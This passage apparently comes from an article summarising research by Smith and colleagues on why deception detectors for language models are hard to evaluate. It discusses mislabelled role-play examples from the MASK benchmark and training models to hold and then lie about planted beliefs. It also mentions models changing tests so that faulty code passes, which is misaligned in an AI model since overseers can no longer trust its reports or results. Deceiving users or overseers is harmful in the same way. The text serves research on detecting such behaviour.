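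Role-play causes a similar problem. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, and also described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would count its answer to the President as dishonest, but the model deceives nobody if it takes the whole scene for fiction.

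A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. A test that labels this as lying is right only if Gemini still believes it is Gemini.

Wrong labels like these can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test has 100 examples labelled deceptive, of which 30 are role-play. A perfect detector flags only the other 70 and scores 70%, while a crude one that reacts to dramatic scenes might flag 90 and score 90%. Better features or more training data would not fix this, and a team that trusted the test would choose the crude detector.

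The usual substitutes for ground truth are experts, planted truth and synthetic data. Each requires a different assumption:

| Substitute | What the researchers know | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgment | What careful people conclude | The experts can see what matters |
| Planted truth | What they trained the model to do | The training had the intended effect, and natural cases are similar |
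| Synthetic data | Everything, including the true features | Real models work in the same way |

Experts are a good choice for questions that evidence can settle, though even then they can disagree with an official answer, as the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study did. An expert who reads a transcript for signs of deception has the same problem as anyone else. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation to see whether the behaviour follows the model's beliefs, as one might test whether the dog gives up when its owner looks sceptical. This can work, but each example needs a separate small investigation.

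Even when researchers try to plant a false belief in a model, they still have to check what it believes. They can fine-tune the model on invented documents to instill the belief, then train it to lie about it. Smith and colleagues say they began with high hopes for this approach, but earlier tests had found that such training sometimes fails to plant the belief, especially an implausible one. Asking the model no longer works once it has learned to hide the belief. A belief with visible effects is easier to check. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman may give different advice even if it won't say why.

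Synthetic data gives the most certain labels but requires the largest assumption. It worked for studying SAEs because researchers could build a hypothesis, that activations are sparse sums, into the artificial data. There is no comparable account of what happens inside a model when it deceives, and there may be no single pattern to find. Smith and colleagues compare this possibility to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack without containing anything that represents it, because it finds each move by a separate search.

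Another common source of labels is the model's written reasoning, which sometimes states an intention to deceive. Those labels are fairly reliable when the statement is there. But any deception the model doesn't write about is labelled honest, so a detector that only recognises stated intentions to deceive would get a perfect score.

Smith and colleagues conclude that none of the workarounds is enough alone. Because the workarounds fail for different reasons, a detector that does well on both planted lies and cases that experts have investigated deserves more trust than one that scores higher on only one of them. The researchers also suggest the narrower target of detecting specific bad behaviour in today's models, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Such behaviour may be just a habit, so detecting it would be weak evidence that a detector can catch planned deception. But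 a program can compare the test file before and after, which gives the researchers reliable labels.
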